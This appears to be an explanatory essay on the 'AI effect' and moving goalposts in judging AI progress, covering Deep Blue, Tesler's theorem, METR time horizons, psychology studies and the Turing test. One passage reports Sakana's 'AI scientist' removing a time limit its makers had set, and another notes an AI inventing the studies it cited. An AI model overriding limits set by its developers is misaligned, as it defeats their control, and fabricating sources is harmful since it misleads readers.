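# The AI effect and moving goalposts in judging AI progress

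## What the AI effect is and where the idea came from

The AI effect is the tendency to stop regarding an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have complained about it since about 1970, and their standard example is chess.

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds, music and logic. He guessed that if programs could ever beat everyone at chess, they would be "programs of general intelligence", as moody as people and liable to turn down a game because they would rather talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that he found this passage far-fetched even in 1979. The phrase "general intelligence" has since become part of the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI as able as people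 across most cognitive work, though definitions differ.

In February 1996 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who went on to win the match. A New York Times reporter asked scientists and philosophers what it meant, in a story The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter said. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He explained that one could bypass deep thinking in chess, much as one can fly without flapping wings. Hofstadter had thus changed his mind about chess before Deep Blue won a match against Kasparov, which it did in May 1997, by 3½–2½ over six games. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, calls this the first time a machine beat a world champion in standard tournament play. Kasparov kept his title because, as Chabris notes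 in *Brave New Chess World*, it was not at stake.

Davis, who wrote after the 1996 match, gives good grounds for thinking that this was not a mistake. Deep Blue could choose extraordinarily good chess moves but do nothing else. It could not have answered whether a bishop now on a black square will ever stand on a white one. Hofstadter had treated chess as a proxy test, a task used as evidence of a broader ability that nobody can measure directly. Deep Blue passed the test without having that ability, so chess was poor evidence of it.

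Others quoted in the same newspaper story judged Deep Blue differently. The philosopher John Searle called chess "a trivial game", since both players see the whole board and every position has a best move, and thought Deep Blue no more important than a pocket calculator. Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, admitted he had been wrong about the date and the method, since he had expected selective search and Deep Blue relied mostly on brute force. Simon still said, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking."

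The AI effect requires a change of mind, so only Hofstadter's reaction clearly fits the definition. Searle's argument about chess would have been just as good before anyone built a computer, and unless he once thought otherwise, no machine changed his mind. This matters when people cite the effect as a fact about "society", because if enthusiasts write about chess in the 1950s and sceptics write about it in the 1990s, opinion seems to shift even though no one has changed their mind.

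### Turing, Tesler, McCorduck and Brooks

The idea behind the AI effect is older than the complaints about it. In a 1948 report, "Intelligent Machinery", the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent is determined "as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, we have little temptation to imagine intelligence in it. One person may therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not.

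*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) uses this passage to explain why Turing specified that the judges in his test, who must tell a machine from a person through conversation, should be ordinary people and not experts on machines. Gonçalves infers that Turing thought experts would explain the machine's intelligence away. Something similar had already happened with chess. Turing was content with it as a first testbed until 1949, when critics, chiefly the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, dismissed it as rule-bound and pressed for mastery of language instead. No machine played chess well at the time, so they were not reacting to a machine's success.

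The best-known statement of the AI effect comes from Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who later worked at the Xerox research centre PARC. People usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", the version that Hofstadter's book made famous as Tesler's Theorem. But Tesler gives the original wording, from about 1970, in *Adages and Coinages* as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

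The two sentences make different claims. In the popular one, "AI" is a field's label for the problems that computer scientists have not yet solved. A problem loses the label once they solve it, as happened with reading printed text and transcribing speech. This can happen without anyone changing their view of what intelligence is. Tesler's own sentence is about intelligence itself. Tesler explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine can do must be something else. Tesler added that the same people treat animals in the same way, which suggests that the cause is human self-regard more than technology. Someone who reasons like this will never consider a machine intelligent, because they stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it.

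The AI historian Pamela McCorduck described something closer to the popular version in *Machines Who Think*. She called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with only the problems they have not solved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks was closer to Turing when he remarked in 2002 that once people understand a system, they tend to regard it as "just computation".

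These sayings offer at least two explanations for the AI effect, and they lead to different predictions. If Tesler was right that the cause is wounded pride, people should stop calling any machine intelligent once it succeeds. If Turing and Brooks were right that a machine seems less intelligent once people understand it, people should be slower to stop calling a machine intelligent when nobody can explain its workings, and today's language models are much harder to explain than Deep Blue was. Psychologists have since run laboratory studies that bear on which explanation is right.

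### The opposite error

People also make the reverse mistake, known as the ELIZA effect, of reading more mind into a program than is there. The name comes from ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described in 1966. It played a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's own statements back into questions, and some users came to credit it with understanding. Weizenbaum wrote a decade later that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Hofstadter's example of the effect was a cash machine that displays THANK YOU, which a naive customer might take for gratitude.

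It is unclear how deeply ELIZA's users were deluded. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, who studies digital media, argues that people who spend longer with ELIZA soon start to play with it, either goading it into nonsense or helping it stay coherent, much as a reader goes along with a novel. Still, the pull to see a machine as alive is real. Turing noticed it in 1948, again in chess, writing that a game against a machine gives a definite feeling of "pitting one's wits against something alive". In 1996 Friedel, then Kasparov's adviser on computers, described Deep Blue to the Times in a similar way: "You can feel it. You can smell it."

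Gonçalves calls the AI effect the "conceptual dual" of the ELIZA effect. Guarding against one makes the other more likely. A person who resolves never to belittle a machine's achievement will eventually credit a machine with abilities it lacks, and a person determined not to be fooled will dismiss a real achievement. Neither resolution helps people tell which mistake they are making in a given case.

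### Demotion, moved goalposts and normalization

Writers on the AI effect often use the term for three habits that are easier to judge apart.

In the strict sense, the AI effect is when people stop thinking that a task needs intelligence after a machine has solved it. Hofstadter's view of chess is an example. He said what he used to believe about the game and gave a reason for changing his mind.

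Moving the goalposts means replacing or withdrawing a standard after it has been met, so that the original conclusion can stand. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster quoted in the same 1996 story, gave a clear example. He said that people who fear machines need not lose sleep yet, and that the question, now that this line had been crossed, was "what's the new arbitrary measure?" He suggested the board game go, or a tax return that would not bring on an audit. The word "arbitrary" may well have been a joke about the habit. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, anyone who had relied on go for reassurance had to find another test. Saffo offered no opinion on whether chess takes intelligence, and a person can move the goalposts while granting that it does.

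Normalization means losing surprise at a gain because it has become familiar, without changing any stated standard. It is the hardest of these habits to detect because the person has said nothing to compare with an earlier statement. An example needs a measure that stays fixed while the surprise fades, and people in AI now use METR's.

### The time horizon

AI developers compare their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Makers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, publish long tables of these scores, but it is seldom obvious what a score of 70% means for anyone's work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed a unit that outsiders could understand, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it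 succeeds on half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

The procedure starts with people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them on its tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it use tools, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

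P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·ln t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, a reflects the agent's general ability, and b sets how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is one half exactly when a − b·ln t = 0, so the 50% horizon is e^(a/b). For 80% reliability, a − b·ln t must equal ln 4, so the 80% horizon is always shorter.

An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a task much sooner than a person would, so the two hours are not how long it works. It also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

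On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach as much as 27 hours, though on a newer and harder set of tasks. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. If the growth were smooth, it would be under 5% a week, which is the sort of change that people stop noticing.

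In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. In March, a new Anthropic model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt "much too conservative". A reader who sees the same 12-hour figure in December, when it is less than half the best result, will probably feel no surprise. This loss of surprise is normalization, and it happens even though the unit has not changed and nobody has argued that 12 hours of skilled work has become less impressive.

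METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

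A bigger doubt is how well the results apply to work outside the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converted models' scores on a general capability index into METR-style horizons and compared them with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the converted figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The conversion introduces its own errors, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But METR concedes that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, and that agents do substantially worse when people grade all of the work instead of running an automatic check. Readers are therefore right to be careful about taking "27 hours" to mean that an AI can do three days of an engineer's job, though the change since March 2025 is still very large.

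The distinction has practical consequences when the model belongs to a rival. In October 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, entered a leading index of model capability in fourth place, a result Pearl (2026) called "somewhat shocking" in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*. Within days the firm behind the index had updated it, and Kimi was no longer fourth. An American official inclined to relax could accept the new ranking as accurate, while an alarmed colleague could call it a moved goalpost. They couldn't tell from the rank alone who was right; they would need to know why the index changed and what the model can do.

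Governments that watch a rival's AI decide with each release whether to discount the result, and any single decision to do so may be sensible. It is harder to say whether analysts could keep discounting results one at a time until the rival's progress added up to a decisive capability, one that lets a state override its rivals' defences or deterrence.

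## Why a solved task stops counting as intelligence

Turing and Brooks thought that a task stops looking intelligent when people learn how a machine does it. If that causes the AI effect, people who know how a machine works should stop seeing its task as intelligent sooner than people who don't. Explaining an old machine to someone it had impressed should also be enough to produce the effect, without any new success in AI.

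McCorduck's complaint that other fields absorb AI's successes suggests a different cause. A technique that works goes into a product with an ordinary name, such as "spell-checker", and people stop calling it AI. If absorption is the cause, the AI label should disappear as the product becomes common, whether or not users understand how it works, and should return if sellers find that customers like the label.

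Tesler blamed human self-regard. If he was right, the reaction should be strongest in people who care most about human uniqueness, and it shouldn't require any knowledge of how the machine works.

The task may also have been a poor proxy for broader ability all along, as Davis argued about chess. People who reason this way aren't necessarily being defensive, and they should stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence only when the machine that solved it turns out to lack that broader ability.

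More than one of these causes can affect the same person, and any of them could lead someone to say "that's not real intelligence." Anecdotes therefore do little to show which causes are responsible.

### Absorption and the DART planner

There is good evidence that AI gets absorbed into other software. In 1994 the US Commerce Department's report for Congress, *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, found that AI had to some extent "lost identity as a distinct product" because developers were increasingly building it into larger software packages. Waltz, in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave everyday examples, including bank systems that detect credit card fraud and telephone systems that understand speech.

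The Commerce Department also credited AI research of the 1960s and 1970s with windowing, spreadsheets, e-mail and spell-checkers. People used to check spelling themselves, so it could count as a demoted task, but hardly anyone ever thought that delivering a message took intelligence. E-mail was at most a by-product of work in AI laboratories, and enthusiasts who list it among AI's forgotten successes are applying the complaint too broadly.

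The best-known defence case is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART, which helped planners move American forces to the Gulf after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. A large deployment depends on a database that lists what has to move, from where and by when. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) states that creating or changing such a database often took longer than the crisis the plan was for.

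DART's developers worked intensively through the autumn of 1990, and the military's transportation and European commands used the system that winter. A planner could draw up a plan, simulate whether the available ships and aircraft could carry it out, change it and try again. Revising a plan after a simulation had often taken days, and with DART it took minutes.

The Commerce Department wrote that DART alone "reportedly more than offset" all the money that the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, had put into AI research over 30 years. The evidence for this is thin. The department's summary gives no figure for DART's savings. According to the summary, the Defense Department spent about $125 million a year on AI research between 1989 and 1994, or $750 million over six years. DARPA's share was smaller, but over 30 years it must have run to hundreds of millions of dollars. Planners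 got their answers sooner with DART, but that doesn't show that it saved that much. DART also missed the start of the deployment, since its first user manual is dated November 16, 1990, more than three months after the first troops left.

Tate (1996) made a larger claim in *Smart Planning*, the introduction to the proceedings of the research programme that had produced DART. Tate cited the Commerce Department but wrote that DART had paid back all of the US government's investment in AI research over 30 years. This version dropped the word "reportedly" and replaced one agency's spending with the whole government's. Tate also put the cost of the planning programme itself at about $66 million from 1989 to 1998. DART may well have been worth that much to the military, but whether it was worth 30 years of AI research is a guess.

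It is also unclear how much of DART was AI. Berliner and colleagues wrote that its planning functions were "not new capabilities", because planners already performed all the major ones in some way on older systems. The main benefits they listed were modern workstations, an open architecture, a graphical interface, a relational database and planning tools that worked together. They did mention "intelligent systems technologies" that let a planner ask what-if questions. But the programme's plan-generation system, SOCAP, was a separate and later demonstration, according to *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), the final report of BBN, a contractor that worked on both.

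One could therefore describe DART as AI that came to be seen as ordinary software, or as ordinary software that AI's sponsors took credit for. This ambiguity makes foreign militaries harder to assess. An analyst who searched a rival's logistics system for AI might find a database with a good map display and report no AI, even though the rival's staff could now revise a plan in minutes.

Absorption also depends on whether the name AI helps or hurts sales. In 1994 the Commerce Department found that AI had trouble gaining acceptance in the market, so sellers had some reason to drop the name. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* that industry now increasingly markets its systems as "smart" and "intelligent". If people still refuse to call these products intelligent when they are marketed that way, absorption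 can't be the reason.

### Santoro and Monin's experiments

The most direct evidence about self-regard comes from five studies with 5,111 participants, published in 2023 by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then at Stanford. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), they became interested when AlphaGo was beating the best go players. They noticed that people who discussed such milestones often sounded defensive and turned to what AI could not yet do.

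Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. They thought humans shared ten of these with AI, including using language, using logic, recognizing faces and remembering things. They considered the other ten distinctively human, including holding beliefs, being moral, feeling love and having a sense of humour. To check this division, they asked 200 people to rate how capable humans and AI were on each attribute. Participants rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

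In the second study, about 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable traits of trees, then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who read about trees did.

The remaining studies tested whether this result came from thinking of any non-human thing in human terms, or from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find and acting accordingly. The effect kept appearing. In the fifth study, the researchers only mentioned that AI was advancing, and participants still gave more weight to the distinctive attributes. They had learned nothing about how AI works, so this reaction, at least, doesn't depend on seeing a machine's workings.

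Santoro and Monin also predicted that people would rate the attributes that humans share with AI as less essential to being human. But participants considered logic, language and memory no less essential after reading about AI. The usual account of the AI effect is that people discount an ability once a machine has it. The participants in these studies instead gave more weight to the attributes that machines lacked. Santoro and Monin named their finding "the AI Effect", so it is easy to cite as proof of the discounting that they looked for and didn't find.

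The two researchers' results support Tesler's view that machines make people reach for what is still distinctively theirs, but don't show that people then stop counting the machine's abilities as intelligence. In their summary for SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers describe a change in "relative importance", and logic can become relatively less important if other traits become more important. However, they asked what is essential to being human, which is a separate question from what counts as intelligence. A person who now puts humour ahead of logic hasn't denied that a logical machine is intelligent.

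All of this happened in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. People then classed humour and personality as distinctively human, but someone who talks to a chatbot every day might not do so now. If people came to see humour as something AI shares, a better test would be whether they still considered it essential, as they did with logic. This would resemble the AI effect in the strict sense only if they stopped, and a study that measures how people rate each attribute over a short period cannot observe that change.

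### Art and writing

Art is a natural place to look for the same reaction, because many people think creativity is beyond machines. The preprint *Moving the Goal Posts* studied discussions in Reddit's art forums and critics' reviews on the art website Artnet. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, evaluators in both places treated criteria that do not apply to AI as more important and valuable than criteria that do.

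The timing makes this weak evidence by itself. ChatGPT's release is a rough marker for the arrival of AI art, because ChatGPT at first produced only text and image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had reached the public a few months earlier. Anything else that changed art criticism around then could have contributed.

The researchers therefore also ran an online experiment and preregistered it, recording their plan before collecting the data. Some participants evaluated an AI-made sculpture and then a human-made one, while others evaluated only human-made sculptures. Those who had started with the AI's sculpture put more weight on criteria less applicable to AI when they judged the human's work.

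This matches what Santoro and Monin found and extends it from general statements about humanity to judgments of particular objects. It also means a machine's success can change the standard people apply to one another. But the title is a little misleading, because these participants shifted their emphasis while judging a human artist and did not withdraw a standard that a machine had met.

The reaction may depend on how much people care about human uniqueness. Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) found in *Defending humankind* that people like the same artwork less when its label credits AI, because they see it as less creative and feel less awe. The drop was larger among people who believe that only humans can be creative. Since the label was the same for everyone, this difference fits the self-regard explanation better than the idea that people are reacting to how the machine works.

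Millet and colleagues conclude that people who rate AI art lower are defending a shaken view of humanity. But someone who sincerely believes that only humans can create will find a machine's picture less creative even if their pride isn't hurt. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to challenge that belief and see whether ratings of AI art fell further.

The preference for human work seems to last. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes research in which readers marked down writing they knew AI had helped produce, across many studies and about two years of data collection. They saw the text as less authentic, which is a reason to prefer a human author even if the machine is perfectly intelligent.

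Some research points the other way. *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, from the London School of Economics, describes a study in which people who saw robots behave emotionally, for instance by dancing, were more likely to support inhumane workplace practices such as replacing workers' meals with shakes. In another study, people who had encountered emotionally intelligent AI were less likely to avoid companies with a record of mistreating employees. Seeing machines as more human had apparently led participants to see people as less human. When the robots had extreme abilities unlike a person's, people saw one another as more human instead.

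So people may defend human distinctiveness mainly against machines that are obviously different from them, such as Deep Blue. A chatbot that jokes and consoles is much less obviously different, and people who use it may lower their opinion of humans instead of raising the standard for machines.

### What researchers think is missing

If chess and similar tasks were simply poor proxies for intelligence, people's idea of intelligence should stay the same as individual tasks stop counting as evidence of it. Højer and colleagues asked 303 researchers, mostly academics in fields such as language processing, machine learning and neuroscience, which criteria mattered for their use of the word "intelligence". About 86% chose generalization, 83% chose adaptability, and the same share chose reasoning, while 74% chose solving specific problems in a familiar domain.

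Only 29% of the researchers agreed that the language models of the time were intelligent. Between 54% and 59% said the models fell short on each of the three most popular criteria, but only 32% said they lacked problem solving. Most did not deny that the models could solve problems in familiar domains, but doubted whether this ability extended to unfamiliar ones.

Researchers associated intelligence with adapting to new situations before ChatGPT existed, so they didn't invent that requirement to exclude it. The survey's criteria drew on 72 definitions of intelligence that other researchers had collected by 2007, and those definitions already stressed adaptation. In 2019, François Chollet used a similar idea to distinguish skill from intelligence.

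But respondents picked from the survey's list only once, between November 2024 and January 2025, and models have improved a lot since. It would be useful to ask the same people whether they still think models can't reason and, if they have changed their minds, whether they still think reasoning matters. Someone who now said that models can reason but no longer picked reasoning from the list would be showing the AI effect.

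Researchers' goals may also affect what they call intelligent. In the survey, only about 16% said that developing intelligent systems was one of their goals, and they were more likely than the others to call current systems intelligent. Having that goal may have made them more generous in judging current systems, or people who already think machines can be intelligent may be more likely to try to build them. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

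People can also disagree about the same piece of work because they expect different things of AI. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave readers two texts on one topic, one by a person and one by an AI, without saying which was which. About nine in ten identified the AI's text anyway. Readers who rated the AI's text higher praised its logic and evidence, unaware that the AI had made up the studies it cited. Readers who rated it lower complained that it lacked evidence and reasoning, and mostly said the human text had the depth they found missing in the AI's.

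Cun and colleagues conclude that readers' prior views of AI shaped their ratings. That is plausible, but the experiment compared one pair of texts, with groups of 80 and 49 readers. The readers gave their opinions of AI writing alongside their ratings, so some may have formed those opinions from the texts.

None of these studies tested intelligence analysts or the officials who rely on them. The participants had nothing at stake, and most were members of the public. An analyst has colleagues who can object and earlier assessments that can prove embarrassing. Those pressures might correct a defensive reaction or make the analyst cling to it.

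None of the studies followed the same people over years, which is how long the AI effect is supposed to take. The two years of writing research covered many separate studies, so it shows that new readers kept reacting, but not whether any one reader's reaction lasted. Simmons reports that in 2023 Monin thought the effect was probably growing in society. In their summary for SPSP, Santoro and Monin asked whether people might instead become inured. The experiments so far are compatible with both possibilities.

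### Single advances and the whole arc

In the 2024 Astral Codex Ten essay *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that people keep promising to believe AI is intelligent once it does some particular thing, but still don't believe it when it does. He considers three ways to interpret this.

Perhaps intelligence is unexpectedly easy to mimic, and the machines have succeeded through simple tricks, as ELIZA did. Perhaps the human ego is so fragile that people will never accept a machine as intelligent. Or perhaps intelligence is always made of parts that don't seem intelligent, such as search, statistics or pattern matching, and a mind seems magical only until we understand how it works.

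The cheap-trick reading restates the poor-proxy explanation, and the fragile-ego reading restates Tesler's point about self-regard. The idea that intelligence has unintelligent parts is close to Turing's remark about knowing a machine's rules but goes further. Turing described how an observer's opinion changes, while Alexander suggests that the observer would be just as disappointed after seeing the workings of a person. If so, dull workings are not evidence against a machine's intelligence. They are not evidence for it either, since a pocket calculator also has them, so one still has to ask what the machine can do.

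Alexander endorses all three readings and thinks the choice between them depends partly on how many advances one considers. Calling a single advance a mere trick tends to feel right, but doing the same to many tends to feel like "culpable moving of goalposts". Considering the whole history as soberly as possible, Alexander leans towards the view that intelligence is made of unintelligent parts.

The essay's opening example shows why single advances look small when examined closely. The Japanese startup Sakana built an "AI scientist" that proposed ideas about computer programs, tested them and wrote papers on the results. Experts found the papers trivial and badly reasoned. The system attracted attention because it removed a time limit its makers had set, which sounded like a machine breaking its restraints. But the programmer Jimmy Koppel pointed out that its coding component works by showing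 a model an error and asking for a fix. In this case the error was that time had run out, so the model removed the limit.

Koppel's explanation is convincing, and so are many others like it. Alexander recalls that people dismissed AlphaGeometry, a program that proves theorems in geometry, because it handled only certain types of question and its proofs interested nobody. That was a fair description of AlphaGeometry in 2024, but it was a poor predictor of later progress, as AI systems have since solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

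How can a series of reasonable dismissals add up to an unreasonable one? Probability theory gives one answer. Suppose that someone is unsure whether a system has some general ability, and the system passes a test. The odds should change like this:

new odds = old odds × P(pass | general ability) / P(pass | no general ability)

Deep Blue showed that a machine without general ability could win at chess, which pushes the fraction on the right close to 1, so a win at chess should hardly change anyone's mind. If the fraction for some other task is 1.5, a pass is still weak evidence, and ignoring it is only a small mistake. But ten such passes, if they are independent, multiply the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, which is about 58. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 100 should now be at 58 to 100, a probability of about 37%. An analyst who ignored each pass because it was weak evidence would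 still be at 1 to 100.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the passes are independent. If the same trick explains all ten, they may be little better evidence than one. The most obvious possibility is that the model saw the questions in its training data. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that researchers suspected this when a GPT model solved the Winograd schemas, puzzles about which noun an ambiguous pronoun refers to. They may have been right about the puzzles, but Alexander knows of nobody who still claims that the models can't use pronouns correctly.

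## When changing the standard is justified

The researchers who suspected that a GPT model had seen the Winograd schemas in training were questioning whether it had really passed. People can also respond to a machine's success in other ways, and it is easier to judge them if we write out how such a dispute goes:

1. Before anyone has run the test, a person says that any system that passes test T has ability A.
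2. A system passes T.
3. The person still denies that the system has A.

These can't all be true if A means the same thing throughout. The person can accept that the system has A, deny that it really passed, admit that T was a poor proxy, or change what A means.

Changing a standard can be justified when it was based on a bad prediction. In 1979, Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. If he had stuck to that guess, he would have had to credit Deep Blue with general intelligence in 1997.

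Disputing an AI system's passing result is legitimate when the system broke conditions that everyone understood in advance, for instance by having seen the questions or received human help. Others can check such a complaint by writing new questions. Someone who suspects cheating but can't name any result that would remove the suspicion is refusing to accept the outcome.

Calling T a poor proxy for A is legitimate when there is separate evidence that a system can pass T without having A. Davis had such evidence about Deep Blue, which couldn't answer a simple question about how a bishop moves. But a person who says this admits to having been wrong about T, so others may reasonably put less trust in that person's next test. And if T has little to do with A, machines' earlier failures at T were also weak evidence that they lacked A, so anyone who argued from those failures should withdraw the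 argument.

Changing the meaning of a term such as "reasoning" can also be reasonable, since people often find out what they meant by a word only when they meet a hard case. The new meaning should apply to people as well as machines, and anyone who adopts it should still score their old prediction by the old meaning. They are moving the goalposts if they don't acknowledge that machines have met the old standard. Someone might say, "Machines can now do what I called reasoning in 2020, and I have since decided that reasoning involves more."

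Many accusations of goalpost-moving fail because nobody claimed that passing the test would show the ability in question. Someone who said "No machine is intelligent until it can play chess" made chess necessary for intelligence, but not sufficient. Unless they also said that any machine that can play chess is intelligent, they can consistently deny that Deep Blue is intelligent, even after its win.

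### Chollet on buying skill

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet gave a general reason to doubt that skill at a task shows intelligence. AI researchers usually measured progress by comparing machines with people at particular tasks, such as board games and video games. Chollet pointed out that developers can make a system as skilled as they like at a given task by building in knowledge of it or supplying enough training data.

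Suppose one pupil has memorized every product up to 12 × 12 and another has learned how to multiply. Both will get full marks on a test that stays within that table. To find out which pupil can multiply, a teacher has to ask for a product outside it, such as 37 × 48, and should also ask how much practice each pupil needed.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. Leaving out the weights that Chollet attached to different tasks, the formula is roughly:

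intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Generalization difficulty is how far the test situations differ from those a system prepared for, priors are what it knew at the start, and experience is the practice it had. If two systems with the same priors reach the same skill at equally unfamiliar tasks, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent. On this view, AlphaGo's victory was weak evidence of its intelligence, because the program had learned from far more positions than any person could study.

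Chollet published this definition before large language models became well known, so people who already accepted it could discount those models' exam scores without changing their standard. But the definition is disputable. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills. The speaker grants that this efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence.

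The denominator is also hard to measure. A language model has trained on much of the internet, while a person has years of childhood and a brain shaped by evolution, and nobody knows how to put these on one scale. A determined sceptic can therefore always attribute a machine's skill to its training or built-in knowledge rather than to efficient learning. For some purposes, such as breaking into a rival state's networks, it doesn't matter how efficiently a model learned.

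### A rule from the philosophy of science

In the 2026 essay *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 asks how to tell goalpost-moving from a "false summit", where a climber reaches what looked like the top and genuinely discovers that the mountain goes higher. The essay takes its answer from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who asked when scientists may revise a theory to save it from conflicting evidence.

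Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth kept adding small extra circles, called epicycles, to make their model fit. According to the essay, these additions explained existing data but predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws required, later astronomers also saved their theory by adding an unseen planet. But they calculated where it should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune. Lakatos called the first kind of revision degenerating and the second progressive.

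Under this rule, critics of AI may change the standard if the new one leads to predictions that could turn out false. A critic who says "chess wasn't enough, because a machine without general ability will fail at X" can be proved wrong if such a machine succeeds at X, but a critic who says only "that isn't real intelligence" has made no testable prediction.

Lakatos also wanted some of the new predictions to come true. Urbain Le Verrier, who had done the calculations for Neptune, later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan. This was as reasonable as predicting Neptune, but Vulcan didn't exist, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. Similarly, a critic of AI is right to make testable predictions, but if AI systems keep passing the critic's tests sooner than expected, the critic should at some point conclude that the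 theory behind the predictions is wrong.

The rule is also easy to satisfy with an uninformative prediction. Someone who designs a new test by searching for things current models can't do already knows that current models will fail it. The predictions worth recording are about later models, such as how long it will be before one passes the test and what kind of advance that will take.

### The Turing test

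Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as thinking if a questioner, conversing by text with a machine and a person, could not reliably tell which was which. He treated passing as a sufficient sign of thought, but allowed that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would fail.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported the first good evidence of a machine passing this original three-party version. They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI on a split screen and had five minutes to decide which was the person. The researchers analysed 1,023 games.

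When Jones and Bergen told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, interrogators picked it over a real person as the human 73% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B scored 56% with the same instructions. When the researchers left out the persona and told the models little more than to convince the interrogator they were human, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%.

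One objection to the pass is that the credit belongs to the people who wrote the persona, who tried five prompts on seven models and chose the best combination. Jones and Bergen call this "a distinction without a difference", since developers could train a model to behave that way by default. That is a fair answer to the question of whether the system can pass. But Bergen concedes part of the objection in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, which discusses the version of the study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Bergen says the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so.

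Another way is to say that five minutes is too short or that the judges were too naive. But Turing himself suggested five minutes, and he predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after that long. Interrogators who faced GPT-4.5 without its persona were right 64% of the time, so even the weaker result meets his forecast, about 25 years late. The researchers also ran a replication with 15-minute conversations, and UC San Diego reports that models passed as human in those too. Knowledge of language models did not consistently help interrogators in either group of participants. A test with expert judges and money at stake, which Jones and Bergen themselves suggest, is still a reasonable thing to want. But it would be a new and harder test, and its absence is not a reason to deny that a machine passed the old one.

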